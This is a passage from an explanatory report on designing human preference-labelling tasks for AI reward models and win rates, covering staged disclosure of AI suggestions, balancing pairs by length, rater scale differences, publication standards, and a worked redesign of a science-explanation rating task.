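| 3 | Sees a known person's print beside it | Sees the reference or the AI's suggestion |
| 4 | Marks what matches and what differs, then records a conclusion | Keeps or changes the choice |

Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*. In their version, people see the most objective and relevant information first and the most biasing information last. A rater checking a claim about plant pigments would therefore see a textbook passage before an AI's verdict. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet for forensic laboratories in *A practical tool for information management*.

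There is good evidence for the bias this method addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers assigned match scores to faces at random, and people thought a face looked more like a criminal's when they believed software had found a close match.

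There is less evidence that staged disclosure solves the problem. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a unit that already withholds the reference print until the examiner has finished analysing the mark. The unit is also considering hiding the software's match scores and shuffling its candidate list, but these measures need more research. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is unclear how investigators could apply staged disclosure at a crime scene. It is easier to apply in labelling software, which controls what a rater sees and when.

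Staged disclosure is especially useful for hard tasks, where hiding the reference altogether would lower accuracy. The organisers keep the rater's choices from both before and after disclosure. If the answer is checkable, the final choice is probably the better training label. The first choice is the right one for evaluating the AI that made the suggestion, because the rater had not yet seen the AI's verdict.

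Having raters make a first choice before they get help takes more time and can still go wrong. Raters who know that help is coming may rush the first choice, and others may defend it out of pride. The screen should also require the same effort to keep a choice as to change it, since Beck's participants accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work.

Comparing assisted raters with an unassisted group can show whether the assisted raters are rushing. The unassisted raters are chosen at random, never see references or suggestions, and don't expect any. If the assisted raters' first choices are much less accurate than this group's, the assisted raters probably put less effort into them. The unassisted group also shows how often raters agree with the AI when they haven't seen its suggestions. Measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 independent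 labels, and on hard questions those labels will contain more mistakes than assisted ones.

### Balancing the comparisons

Random order is the simplest of the remaining practices. It costs nothing, though it leaves some noise in the labels. Balancing length and source takes more work. Imagine 1,000 pairs in which model X's response is longer than model Y's in 800 and shorter in 200. A developer who wants equal numbers has three options:

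- Discard 600 of the common pairs, which leaves 400.
- Give each rare pair four times the weight. This keeps all the data, but the result is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted pairs.
- Collect 600 more of the rare pairs, for a total of 1,600.

Weighting is a reasonable compromise when new labels are expensive. But balancing can remove real information, as Bu and others found with length. Balancing is better suited to training data than to a published win rate, because if a model usually writes long answers, a balanced sample no longer represents what its users get.

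If the options include a tie and "both bad", raters don't have to invent a preference. Some raters will use these options to avoid difficult reading, so the organisers should look for people who call far more ties than others do on the same pairs. When calculating a win rate, the organisers can count a tie as half a win for each side, provided they report it.

Absolute scores add information that a comparison lacks, such as whether either response is good enough to send to a user. In Tripathi's experiments, scoring responses separately also made AI judges less susceptible to an assertive style. The main difficulty with human scores is that raters use the scale differently. A strict rater might give a good response 3 and a bad one 2, while a lenient rater gives them 5 and 4. If the strict rater scores only the good response and the lenient rater only the bad one, the bad response scores higher,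 4 to 3.

Some raters score more strictly than others. Having the same person score both responses prevents this from biasing the comparison, but it takes twice as much reading as having each rater score one. Subtracting each rater's average score requires less reading and works if the software assigns responses at random. Otherwise, it could lower a response's adjusted score because its rater also saw many good ones.

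The same person's scores also vary. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again shortly afterwards. Very good and very bad ratings were more consistent than those in the middle. A yes-or-no question about whether a response is acceptable may therefore be more useful than a ten-point scale.

People tend to believe text that reads smoothly, so neither scores nor comparisons are ideal for judging factual accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a response into single claims and checking each one. This separates accuracy from style, but it would be too slow for every pair in a large dataset.

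Developers who report win rates should choose the opponents, each opponent's share of the comparisons, and the rules for replacing opponents before they see any results. A fixed list goes out of date as new models appear. Updating it on a schedule, and running the old and new lists side by side for a while, keeps the scores comparable.

### What to publish

Even a well-designed task can mislead people who don't know how it worked. Schoch and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers publish a "human evaluation statement" with each study. It would cover:

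- the type, scale and exact wording of the questions
- the order of the questions and how many each person answered
- the definition of each criterion
- who the annotators were, how the researchers recruited them and what they were paid

Researchers seldom published such details at the time. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences. Of these papers, 55% gave the number of participants, 18% gave their demographics, and 12.5% reported other design details, such as the order of items or how the researchers randomised it.

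Disclosure in 2025 and 2026 is uneven. *Safe RLHF-V* includes its scoring instructions and Arena publishes its sampling rules, while Apple's ranking guidelines became known mainly through leaks. Lambert has observed that fully open preference data is lacking, which suggests that the 2020 proposal is still far from normal practice.

The proposal also needs additions for preference labels. Readers should know what references or suggestions raters saw, which version of the guidelines applied, and how the organisers screened raters and chose the pairs. Screenshots would show the display better than a description.

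Schoch and colleagues suggest putting some details in supplementary material because conference papers have page limits. Companies have stronger reasons to withhold details. For example, publishing current screening questions would give candidates the answers. But a company can publish the passing rule now and the questions once it stops using them.

### A labelling task redesigned

A developer wants to train a reward model on explanations of everyday science and publish the new chatbot's win rate. The budget covers 60 raters and 3,000 pairs, with one label per pair.

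The original instruction is:

"We want to confirm that our new model explains science better. How much more helpful is its answer? Note how it avoids padding."

The developer interviews 20 pilot raters and learns that some judge the answers as if for a child and others as if for a biology student. The revised instruction is:

"Which response would better help an adult with no scientific training who asked this question? Treat a misleading error as more serious than any fault of style. Count length only if it makes the response easier or harder to use. Choose 'About equal' if neither is better, or 'Both unacceptable' if you would send neither."

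The screen and the pairing plan change too.

| Part of the task | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Three, all won by the concise answer | Four drawn at random for each rater from a pool in which longer and shorter answers win equally often |
| Names | "New model" and "Old model" | "A" and "B", in random order |
| Buttons | "Slightly more helpful" and "Much more helpful" | "A", "B", "About equal" and "Both unacceptable" |
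| AI suggestion | Highlighted from the start | Removed |
| Reference answer | Above the responses | For training pairs with a checkable answer, shown after the first choice to three-quarters of raters |
| Pairs for the win rate | The same 3,000 pairs as for training, all against the old model | 1,000 unselected pairs, half against the old model and half against a mid-strength rival |
| Pairs for training | All 3,000 pairs, in most of which the new model's answer is shorter | 2,000 separate pairs, 500 for each combination of opponent and longer response |

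For the training pairs, the software generates several responses to each question to fill all four combinations. For the win rate, it uses each model's ordinary response, whatever its length, and nobody sees a reference.

The developer publishes separate results for the two opponents as well as the overall win rate. With 1,000 labels from 60 raters, and a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater, the margin of error on the overall win rate would be about 4 percentage points.

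If the original task takes two minutes per label and the revised one takes three, rating time rises from 100 hours to 150. Half-hour interviews add another ten hours. The developer could save some of this time by showing references only for questions that raters often get wrong.

The new instruction still reflects a choice of audience, and answers for biology students would need a different instruction. Some raters may also recognise the new model by its style. Before paying for all 3,000 labels, the developer can run a small split-ballot test of the original and revised tasks.
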